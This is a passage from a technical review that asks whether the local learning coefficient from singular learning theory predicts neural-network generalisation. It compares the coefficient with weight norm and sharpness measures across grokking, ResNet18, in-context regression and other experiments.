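Other work gives reason to expect the agreement between LLC and weight norm in van Wingerden's plots. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes training after memorisation as a search for the smallest weight norm among solutions with zero training loss, in which the norm falls as the network moves towards the generalising solution. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations and also found that the norm shrank steadily during the transition.

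A falling weight norm can lower the estimated LLC directly. In a quadratic network, the output is a product of three weights, and the main part of the curvature grows with the fourth power of their scale. Shrinking all the weights by 10% therefore reduces this curvature by about a third. If the sampler responds to curvature, the LLC estimate falls too.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weight norm causes the delay. In ordinary training with p = 59, networks generalised when their norm had fallen to about 55, whether the training set was 30% or 65% of the table. They repeated the training while rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm fixed. The networks still generalised, but a higher norm made them slower. Raising the fixed norm by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time they took.

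The norm therefore affects how long grokking takes, but a network can generalise without its norm changing. Networks with a fixed norm would be a good test of the LLC, because their norm cannot follow the test loss, so a fall in the estimated LLC would contain information that the norm does not.

The norm also fails as a guide in some other settings. Truong and colleagues review experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay while their norm grew. In their own experiments, layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations, weakened the link between the norm and the time to grok.

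Relative flatness, a measure of sharpness that accounts for the size of the weights, also changes when a network generalises. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured it in a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The solution stayed sharp during memorisation and became much flatter around when generalisation began. When they penalised flat solutions in image and language networks, generalisation came later. This is evidence that flatness affects generalisation rather than only correlating with it, although it comes from tasks other than modular arithmetic.

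*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity as the smallest size to which it can be compressed without losing much accuracy. This complexity also rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (such as weight decay) stayed complex and did not generalise.

The LLC has a better theoretical basis than most of these quantities, but the modular addition experiments give little reason to prefer it as a predictor. Its late divergence from the Hessian trace shows that the two measures are different, but test accuracy was no longer changing by then, so the divergence is not evidence that the LLC predicts accuracy better.

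### Predicting when a network will grok

A more demanding test is to predict differences between runs. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of those, he estimated the LLC before and after the transition and calculated the change in free energy. He expected the time between memorising and generalising to grow exponentially with the fall in free energy.

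The logarithm of the time had a linear trend with the free-energy change, but the fit was weak. The sign of the slope is also unclear. Lakkapragada's formula predicts a positive slope, but he reports a negative one as support for it. The prediction and the result agree only if he measured the change in the opposite direction from the one he defined. In a similar experiment on another small model, the sign of the slope depended on how he identified the transitions, and he called that result inconclusive.

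The hypothesis is doubtful in any case. Lakkapragada took it from Arrhenius's law in chemistry, which says that the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states. The difference in energy between the states determines which one is favoured, not how fast the change happens, so a large fall in free energy can follow a high barrier or a low one. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

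Ordinary training settings predict the time to grok much better, at least across different configurations. Kataria fitted a formula using network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, and it explained 73% of the variation in the time to grok. The amount of data mattered most. Doubling it made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times faster.

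### Equal loss, tracking and the number of independent tests

The experiments on quadratic networks support, in one important case, the claim that a lower learning coefficient predicts better generalisation when training loss is equal. After memorisation, the network had nearly the same training loss at the peak of the LLC curve and at the end of training, but its validation accuracy was much better at the end, when the LLC estimate was lower.

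But the 100 runs repeat the same comparison between an earlier and a later stage. Any quantity that falls after memorisation will pass this test, even if it is unrelated to generalisation. A stronger test would compare finished networks with equal training loss, equal width and different test losses. Lakkapragada's 500 runs could have provided this comparison, since 332 of the networks did not grok, but he estimated the LLC only for those that did.

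In grokking experiments, the estimated λ and the test loss fall together once the network has memorised the data. This does not always hold in other training, where λ can rise as a network learns a more accurate and more complex solution. Even in grokking, the estimate keeps falling after validation accuracy has stopped improving, so a further fall does not mean that the network is still getting better at the task.

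Test accuracy can rise long after training accuracy without the model moving from one minimum to another with a lower λ. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solved a simple model in which one weak feature determines the answer and many other features are noise. The model first uses the noise to classify the training examples correctly, and learns the useful feature much later. When there are fewer noise features than training examples, the loss has only one minimum, apart from a change of sign in two weights. The delay occurs even without weight decay, because the weak feature produces a small gradient and the model learns it slowly.

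In that model, the training loss is still above its lowest value in the early phase, even when training accuracy is high, and this phase is not a second minimum. The accuracy curves look like those of a network that groks, but it would be wrong to explain them by two minima with different learning coefficients. To rule out the same situation in a real network, researchers have to check that the memorising phase is close to a minimum of the training loss, which they cannot do from accuracy alone.

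## Image classifiers trained with different settings, and rival predictors

Lau and colleagues made the best-known comparison of trained networks with nearly equal training loss. They trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes.

### The ResNet18 experiment

Lau and colleagues varied one training setting at a time. The learning rate scales each training step, and the batch size is the number of images used to compute it. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to the next one. An L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, adds α times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

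| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5, from 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 7, from 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 10, from 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |
| Learning rate | the same 5 | batch size 512, momentum 0.9 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | the same 7 | learning rate 0.01, momentum 0.9 | 100,000 |
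| L2 penalty α | 6, from 0 to 0.1 | learning rate 0.0005, momentum 0.9 | 15,000 |
| L2 penalty α | the same 6 | learning rate 0.001, no momentum | 50,000 |

They ran each of these 46 settings with five random seeds and estimated the LLC at 20 to 50 checkpoints per run. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached zero training loss, so training loss could not have distinguished them. Stronger L2 penalties were also associated with lower estimates.

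Lau and colleagues present the results as curves with 95% confidence intervals. They do not give numbers for the size of the effects, and they did not compute a correlation between the estimates and test accuracy.

### Why the pattern is weak evidence of prediction

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) had already described the main problem with such designs. A training setting may improve generalisation by lowering a complexity measure, or it may affect the two independently, in which case the measure has no effect of its own on generalisation.

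If the routes are separate, the LLC will still rank networks correctly when only the learning rate varies, but it will not help to choose between two networks trained at the same learning rate, and it may fail when another setting varies. The test is also easy to pass within one series of runs, because any quantity that falls steadily as the learning rate rises will put the five groups in the right order.

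The series are not independent either. In a common approximation, the random noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is proportional to learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum)). By that formula, the noise varies 40-fold across the learning rates, 64-fold across the batch sizes and 10-fold across the momentum values. Five of the seven series may therefore mostly repeat the same intervention, changing the amount of noise.

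The batch-size series also varies the amount of training. In 100,000 steps, a network goes through the training set 32 times with batches of 16 and 2,048 times with batches of 1,024.

In the L2 series, Lau and colleagues trained with the penalty but sampled the loss without it, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of the sampled loss. For example, if a model has a single parameter with loss (w − 1)²/2 and penalty 0.1w², training ends at w = 0.833, where the loss without the penalty is 0.0139. With 50,000 examples, nβ is 4,621. A long sampling run drifts to w = 1 and gives an estimate of about −64, although the true coefficient is ½. The 2,000 short steps used in this series would still give about −23.

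The bias cannot have been that large in most of the ResNet18 runs, because negative estimates were rare and Lau and colleagues removed them. But the bias lowers the estimate more when the penalty is stronger, and they reported lower estimates with stronger penalties.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes the experiments on learning rate, batch size and momentum as a crucial "sanity check" on LLC estimates, because the estimates moved as expected of a complexity measure. If researchers trust the estimates because they fall under settings known to produce better networks, it would be circular to also count that fall as evidence that a low LLC predicts better networks.

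Experiments with other optimisers show that the training method affects the LLC, but they do not connect the LLC to test performance. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits 80 times each with SGD and entropy-SGD, which is designed to find regions of low free energy. As expected, entropy-SGD gave lower estimates. The estimates varied little between runs of the same method.

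*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent, which takes larger steps in flatter directions, on small networks that classify digits and items of clothing. Natural gradient descent led to higher LLC estimates and a larger Hessian trace over a range of network sizes. Switching a partly trained network from SGD to natural gradient descent often raised the estimate. Keeping SGD and raising its learning rate a hundredfold did not, although the training and validation losses both fell sharply. The paper reports no correlation between the LLC and test performance.

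### Sharpness and the rescaling objection

Researchers have studied sharpness as a predictor of generalisation for much longer than they have studied the learning coefficient. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima are simple because they take fewer bits to describe. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues observed that sharpness correlated with worse generalisation when they varied the batch size. Common measures of sharpness are the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), its largest eigenvalue, and the average rise in loss under random perturbations of the weights.

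Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function, so a network can generalise well at a minimum of almost any sharpness.

For example, suppose a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), has one training example, x = 1 with the answer 1. For positive w₁, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and the trace of the Hessian at a solution is 2(w₁² + w₂²).

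| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Function for positive x | Hessian trace | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 4 | 1/2 |
| (0.1, 10) | x | 200 | 1/2 |
| (0.01, 100) | x | 20,000 | 1/2 |

The objection does not apply to the LLC, because such rescaling does not change it. Lau and colleagues point out that this holds only in the limit of small tolerances. A sampler always works at some fixed scale, so rescaling can still change an estimate of the LLC.

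In the ResNet18 experiments that scale was fairly coarse. In the learning-rate and momentum series, the sampler took 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the loss is quadratic with curvature s in some direction, the last tenth of such a run contributes about

½ · (1 − exp(−2.6s))

to the estimate instead of ½. A direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.46, but one of curvature 0.1 contributes 0.12 and one of curvature 0.01 only 0.013. For the flatter directions, the contribution is nearly proportional to curvature, as it is in the Hessian trace.

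Lau and colleagues note that their estimator most resembles a family of sharpness measures based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test loss of randomly perturbed networks. The main difference is that these measures usually draw the perturbations from a normal distribution, while the estimator uses a distribution shaped by the loss.

### The soft rank of the Hessian

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, answer the rescaling objection in another way. The objection assumes that rescaling is free, but training with weight decay penalises large weights, so different scalings of the same function no longer have the same total loss. For a weight decay of strength a and Hessian eigenvalues s₁, s₂, …, they propose to measure flatness by the soft rank:

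s₁/(s₁ + a) + s₂/(s₂ + a) + …

The soft rank counts an eigenvalue well above *a* as nearly 1 and one well below *a* as nearly 0. As *a* goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which rescaling does not affect. Muta and Imaizumi proved that the rank gives a lower bound on the learning coefficient, and *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* argues that it also gives an upper bound.

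The formula given earlier implies that the estimated LLC is exactly half the soft rank with a = γ/(nβ) when the loss is quadratic and the sampling run is long with small steps. The two measures can differ when the loss is not quadratic, which is the case singular learning theory was developed to handle.

Shoham and colleagues prove that, for large n, the expected generalisation gap is the soft rank divided by n, under two main conditions. The network must be calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and its errors and confidence must be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.

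Without calibration, the gap also depends on a factor that compares the network's errors with its stated uncertainty. The paper argues that one cannot estimate this factor from an overfitted network's training data. There the factor is close to zero because the network makes almost no errors, but on new data it can be very large if the network is confidently wrong. Two networks with the same soft rank can therefore have very different gaps. Since the estimated LLC is half the soft rank in the quadratic case, it would also miss this difference.

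### The comparison of forty measures

Jiang and colleagues set the standard for comparing predictors of generalisation in 2019, four years before Lau and colleagues published their estimator of the learning coefficient. They trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), depth, width and optimiser. They also repeated runs and used a dataset of house numbers, which brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

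They stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01, because differences in final training loss could otherwise predict generalisation. Even the small differences in loss left by this rule correlated with the generalisation gap. Lau and colleagues instead trained for a fixed number of steps.

Jiang and colleagues then compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, using Kendall's rank correlation τ. The correlation is 1 if a measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it ranks every pair wrongly. A τ of 0.76 means the measure ranks 88% of pairs correctly.

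To reduce confounding, they also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. For example, an imaginary measure that captures a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 over all networks, but a within-group average of only 0.11.

| Measure | Learning rate | Batch size | Weight decay | Dropout | Average of seven | All networks |
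|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.665 | −0.262 | −0.073 | −0.762 | −0.434 | −0.537 |
| Weight norm | 0.174 | 0.236 | 0.124 | −0.516 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.716 | 0.542 | 0.591 | −0.359 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.762 | 0.570 | 0.741 | 0.148 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| The training setting itself | 0.733 | 0.652 | 0.735 | 0.969 | – | – |

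Measures of sharpness predicted generalisation best overall. The spectral-norm bound, which comes from a theorem, ranked networks in roughly the reverse order of how well they generalised. The weight norm was almost useless here, although it followed the LLC closely in a small grokking experiment.

The bottom row of the table shows how well the value of the varied setting alone predicts the gap, for example if one assumes that a higher learning rate generalises better. The best sharpness measure was only slightly better than this rule for learning rate and weight decay, and worse for batch size. The ResNet18 experiment therefore varied settings for which good predictions are easy, so they are only weak evidence of the measure's quality.

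The worst-case sharpness bound was a much poorer predictor when dropout varied. More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap, but the bound tended to rise. The bound would have looked reliable if Jiang and colleagues had varied only learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Nobody has reported how the LLC behaves when dropout varies.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information a measure provides about the generalisation gap when any two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, while the true gap with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added scored 0.050. They call their method only a small step towards establishing causes.

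Later results for sharpness were mixed. Shoham and colleagues cite *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) for cases where a larger top Hessian eigenvalue went with a smaller generalisation gap.

### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that such comparisons lose information by reducing each network to one number. They tested all 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures on 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser. They trained at least 48 networks for each combination and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, 455 in total.

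The test compares pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap, and the contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which it has the larger one. If the measures were unrelated to the gap, the rate would be about 50%.

The scale of the perturbation mattered a great deal. Cheng and colleagues perturbed each weight in proportion to its size. The usual Hessian measures describe the limit of very small perturbations, while the large-scale versions used random changes of about half the size of each weight. Their complexity measures included the weight norm and the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

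The table gives contradiction rates for networks trained with SGD. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal activations during training. The names indicate which networks lack it.

| Network | Small-scale trace + weight norm | Large-scale trace + weight norm | Large-scale trace + function norm | Large-scale trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| VGG13 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 21.2% |
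| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 19.1% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 17.5% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% | 46.3% |

The advantage of combining two measures is smaller than it appears in the last two columns. A single measure ranks every pair of networks, while a combination makes no prediction when its two measures disagree. Suppose each measure ranks 80% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so the contradiction rate is 4/68, or about 6%. This is lower than the 20% for each measure alone only because the combination leaves out the 32% of pairs on which the measures disagree.

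The large-scale trace paired with the function norm had a contradiction rate of at most 12.8% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was WideResNet without batch normalisation, where no pair of measures had a rate below 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures would help or whether generalisation in that case depends on something else.

Scale also matters for LLC estimates. In the longer ResNet18 sampling runs, a weight in a flat direction moved by about 0.024. Under a common initialisation scheme, weights in that network's widest layers start at around 0.02, so these perturbations are not small. If estimated LLCs do predict generalisation in such networks, they may do so because they measure sharpness at a useful scale rather than because they approximate λ.

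### What a fair test of the LLC would involve

No published study appears to have compared the LLC with rival measures across a large and varied set of trained networks. Cheng and colleagues did not include the LLC among their measures. The claim that a lower LLC predicts lower test loss at equal training loss has therefore not been put through the kind of test that several other promising measures failed.

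Such a study would vary many settings together, including dropout, width and optimiser, and stop every run at the same training loss. It would compare the LLC with the weight norm, the Hessian trace and large-scale sharpness, and with predictions from the training settings alone. It should also include some architectures without batch normalisation, since these were the hardest cases for sharpness.

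*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a stricter test than an average score. It takes two configurations that differ in exactly one setting, compares every run of one with every run of the other, and records how often the measure ranks the two runs in the wrong order. Five runs of each configuration give 25 comparisons. Repeating this for many pairs of configurations produces a distribution of error rates, which can reveal that a measure fails whenever a particular setting, such as weight decay, changes, even if its average score is good.

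Comparing runs with identical settings would be a stronger test, because the settings could not explain any difference. Networks that differ only in their random seed usually have similar test accuracy, so these comparisons need precise measurements. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 95% has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. Smaller training sets would help because they make results vary more between seeds.

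Researchers would also have to fix the sampler settings before looking at any test results, because a measure tuned to match those results has an advantage over its rivals that may disappear on new networks. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), for example, proposes a family of sharpness measures with an adjustable parameter and reports the parameter value that correlates best with the generalisation gap of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. The LLC estimator could be tuned in the same way, since it has at least four adjustable quantities: step size, run length, temperature and the pull towards the trained weights.

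Researchers also need to choose the outcome in advance. Test loss is the natural choice because the λ/n law concerns it, while the generalisation gap depends on the singular fluctuation. In practice, the choice may matter little when training loss is equal. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* found only small differences between sharpness's correlations with test error and its correlations with the gap.

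The compute needed would not be prohibitive for networks of this size. In the learning-rate series, Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC 30 times per run, which meant processing twelve times as many images as in training. Estimating it only once, after training, would have reduced the images per run from about 200 million to 21.5 million. At that rate, the compute they used for 208 runs would cover roughly 1,900 networks, close to the 2,187 in the main comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Large language models require more compute. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports about 3.5 hours on one high-end processor for a single estimate on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and training many such models for comparison would take far more.

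## Cases where the coefficient and test performance move apart

In most reported cases where a lower λ does not accompany better test performance, the networks also differ in training loss. These cases therefore cannot refute the claim that, at equal training loss, a lower λ goes with a lower test loss. They can still count against the other two claims, that λ tracks test loss during training and that it carries information about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

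### Learning more usually raises the coefficient

A network can have a very low λ because it has learned almost nothing. Suppose the pre-activation of every unit in the last hidden layer of a ReLU network is below zero by some margin on all possible inputs, so these units always output zero. Small changes to the weights into or out of these units then have no effect, and only the output bias matters. When that bias is at its best value, the network predicts the average answer for every input. This is a local minimum with λ = 1/2, however many parameters the network has.

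To predict better, a network has to use more of its parameters, which usually raises its learning coefficient, λ. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated this increase exactly for a small autoencoder that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs the six. Only one of the six is nonzero in any example. Each input has a vector in the plane, and at the main solutions these vectors form regular polygons. In the pentagon solution, five inputs have a corner each and the sixth has no influence, while in the hexagon solution all six have a corner.

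The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). Rotating the hexagon does not change the function, which leaves 17 directions that do, so λ = 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the function, so λ = 14/2. In a variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs the sixth input's average value, 1/12, for that input.

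| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant sixth output | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

When Chen and colleagues trained these networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, the training and test losses fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose in steps. In one observed sequence, the network moved from the pentagon to its variant, which raises λ by 1.5 and lowers the loss by 10%. The hexagon has the same λ as the variant but a 22% lower loss, so solutions with equal λ can differ in how well they predict. Gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon in these experiments, although the Bayesian posterior made that move between 600 and 700 examples.

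The increase in λ adds little to the expected loss compared with the hexagon's advantage over the pentagon. With 1,000 examples, the λ/n law adds 0.0015 to the expected loss when λ rises by 1.5, while the hexagon's advantage is 0.0103. Both figures are measured in half the squared error.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a language model. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text and divided the training run into stages at the points where the estimated LLC levelled off.

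| Training steps | What the model learns | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | to predict the next token (word or word fragment) from the current one | rises |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens | rises |
| 6,500–8,500 | to attend to the previous token | falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it | rises |

The test loss fell while the estimate mostly rose. The estimate fell only in the stage from 6,500 to 8,500 steps. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that interactions between the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, may be involved. The same four stages appeared in all five of their runs from different random seeds.

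These estimates are less reliable than the exact values for the autoencoder. The checkpoints are not local minima, and the sampler used nβ of about 22 and a pull of γ = 100. With these settings, a direction with a curvature of 4.6 contributes only half of what it should, and flatter directions contribute less. The curve may therefore show changes in the steeper directions more than changes in λ.

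Training loss fell along with test loss in both experiments, so neither tests whether a lower coefficient predicts better generalisation at equal training loss. Muta and Imaizumi's bound does not apply either, because it covers only parameters close to a global minimum. But the results do show that, without the loss curves, a rise or fall in the LLC estimate is not enough to determine whether predictions are improving. In grokking, the estimate and the test loss fall together after the network has memorised its data. In the language model, they usually move in opposite directions but fall together for 2,000 steps.

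### A general solution gives way to a specialised one

A network can also move from a simpler solution that works on new tasks to a more complex one that works better on its training tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies this in transformers that have to infer a rule from examples in their input.

Each input sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance 0.125. The eight weights, which define the task, stay the same within a sequence, and the transformer has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks at random and built each training sequence from one of them. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a transformer with a new task for every sequence. The transformers had 2.65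 million parameters and trained for 150,000 steps.

There are two good ways to make the predictions:

- **Ridge regression** estimates the eight weights from the pairs seen so far, with a penalty on large weights. It does not use the list of training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.
- **The specialised method** compares the pairs with each of the M training tasks and averages the tasks according to how well they fit. If task A's squared errors so far add up to 0.5 and task B's to 2.5, A gets about 3,000 times the weight of B.

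Ridge regression needs about eight pairs to determine eight unknown weights, while one or two pairs may be enough to pick out one task from 16. The specialised method is therefore the best possible predictor for the training source, and it has lower loss than ridge regression on both training and held-out sequences. It memorises the 16 tasks rather than the individual sequences. On a new task it can only combine those 16, so it may do badly even after many pairs.

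Networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the specialised method at the end of training, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose.

| Training tasks M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour after 150,000 steps |
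|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | specialised |
| 16 | 2,570 | specialised |
| 32 | 3,180 | specialised |
| 64 | 9,200 | specialised |
| 128 | 14,700 | specialised |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |

The network trained on 128 tasks performed best on new tasks a tenth of the way through training. Testing it on held-out sequences from the training tasks would not have revealed the later decline.

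Carroll and colleagues explain the change by the free-energy trade-off, in which a more accurate solution is eventually favoured despite a higher λ. Their LLC estimates for the finished networks fit this account. The estimate for specialised networks rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the smallest M at which networks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The paper plots the estimates but does not report numerical values.

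The evidence has some weaknesses. The value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many tasks, not from a network that used ridge regression while training on, say, 64 tasks. The sampling runs for networks with few tasks had not fully settled, so those estimates may be too low. The estimate also stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, although storing a longer list of tasks should take more information. Carroll and colleagues suspect the networks only approximated the specialised method.

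Estimates during training are less consistent. For some of the smaller values of M in the range, the estimated LLC rose sharply at about the step where performance on new tasks was best, as the explanation predicts. For larger values, the rise was weaker or absent, and performance on new tasks began to worsen at about the time of a general fall in the LLC that affected almost all the networks.

The trade-off also predicts that a network should eventually stop using ridge regression, however many tasks it is trained on, because the specialised method always has a slightly lower loss. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, networks losing the ability to change late in training, and differences between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, but do not settle on one.

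### No fixed relation to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

With 16 to 128 training tasks, the solution with the lower λ seems to be the one that works on new tasks. With very few training tasks, specialised networks had lower λ estimates than the ridge-regression networks but did worse on new tasks, so a low λ is not always a sign of robustness. With a single training task, the ideal specialised predictor applies the same eight weights to every task. Its expected squared error on a new task is about 16, twice the error from always predicting zero.

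Hoogland and colleagues found another counterexample in a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, that learned the same kind of regression from an unlimited supply of tasks. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated LLC fell substantially and its predictions on typical sequences kept improving, but it became worse at learning from sequences with unusually large x values.

Hoogland and colleagues also found that many of the weights in the network's normalisation layers went to zero during these stages. The output then depended on only a few internal dimensions, so many other parameters hardly mattered. They conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. A general flattening of the loss can't fully explain the fall, because the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue began to rise at about step 120,000 while the LLC continued to fall.

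The drop in the LLC looked like simplification, but the network had become less robust. The LLC estimate alone could not have shown which kind of change had occurred. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) acknowledges that geometric measurements in general cannot identify the computation behind a change.

One number also cannot predict behaviour on all unfamiliar inputs because scores on different kinds of unfamiliar input do not always move together. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' scores on several out-of-distribution test sets during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). After removing the influence of performance on the fine-tuning task, it finds that some pairs of scores rise and fall together while others move in opposite directions. The same pair can have a positive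 correlation in one model and a negative one in another.

This limits how well any single measure can predict different scores. If two scores have a correlation of −0.2, for example, no measure can have a correlation above about 0.63 with both. The study did not estimate the LLC, but the same limit applies to it.

### Comparisons between architectures

In Lakkapragada's trial on a wave-shaped function, a wide ReLU network meant to memorise had a lower estimated learning coefficient than a model meant to generalise. This is the only reported case of its kind. Lakkapragada describes it only in a footnote, without the estimates, losses, network sizes or sampler settings, so readers cannot check whether the two models had equal training loss or how much worse the ReLU network predicted.

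Lakkapragada writes that the theory would lead one to expect this result because the ReLU network has so many singularities, but that is doubtful. A redundant parameter leaves λ unchanged rather than lowering it. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the linear model has 21 features, which can represent the wave exactly. Its training-loss coefficient is 21/2 = 10.5. A ReLU network wide enough to fit any 100 answers can usually change each of its 100 predictions independently through small changes to its weights. The training loss then curves in 100 directions, so λ = 100/2 = 50.

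In this example, the memorising network therefore has the higher coefficient. But many of the 100 directions may be nearly flat, and a sampler would largely miss those, so the reversal in the footnote could be an estimation error rather than a property of λ.

Comparing λ between architectures would be risky even with exact values. The models f(x) = w₁w₂²x at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) and f(x) = ax at a = 0 both output zero for every x. If zero is the right answer, λ is 1/4 for the product model and 1/2 for the linear one. Under the λ/n law, a Bayesian learner that averages over many settings predicts better with the product model. But two trained networks at these settings make identical predictions, so their test loss is the same despite the difference in λ. Width alone can also change the estimates. The estimated LLC of the quadratic networks doubled with their width, although all of them generalised.

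The estimated LLC also depends on the difficulty of the task. In another experiment, Lakkapragada trained autoencoders with a middle layer of r units on lists of 100 numbers that varied in only r independent ways. The estimate rose with r, and a straight line explained 99.8% of the variation. The network for r = 80 has a higher estimate than the network for r = 20 because it has more to represent, so the higher estimate does not mean that it does its own task less well.

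### Cases with equal training loss

In Wang and Murfet's bracket task, networks that check nesting and networks that only count brackets do equally well on training and test data. Wang and Murfet estimated how adding particular strings to the training data would change each solution's LLC, and used these estimates to influence which rule new networks learned.

Wang and Murfet first added training strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Both rules, checking nesting and counting brackets, reject these strings, so adding them does not directly favour either rule. The additions raised the LLC of networks that check nesting but hardly changed the LLC of networks that count. They then trained 100 networks on this data, and all of them learned to count. The networks' average accuracy on the omitted strings, where the rules disagree, was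 0.004, compared with 0.310 for networks trained on the original data.

For the opposite effect, Wang and Murfet added strings in which the two counts are almost equal, expecting to raise the LLC of the counting networks. Instead the LLC fell for both kinds of network, and fell more for those that check nesting. The gap between the two LLCs still moved in the intended direction, and average accuracy on the omitted strings rose to 0.497. They suggest that their method did not predict the fall because it is exact only for very small changes to the data.

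The results support the idea that training tends to reach solutions with a lower λ. They also show that the mix of training strings affects which solution has the lower λ, so that solution can have either behaviour on the omitted strings.

The table sorts the cases by what they count against.

| Case | Training loss | λ or its estimate | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and language model during training | falls | mostly rises as test loss falls | the idea that λ and test loss fall together |
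| Regression with 16–128 tasks | falls | higher for the specialised solution | the same idea |
| Regression with very few tasks | low | low, but poor results on new tasks | low λ as a sign of robustness |
| Regression with unlimited tasks, late in training | falls | falls as results on outliers worsen | low λ as a sign of robustness |
| Bracket rules | equal | order depends on the training data | a fixed relation between λ and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
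| Sinusoid | not reported | lower for the memorising network | possibly the claim about equal training loss, if it covers different architectures |

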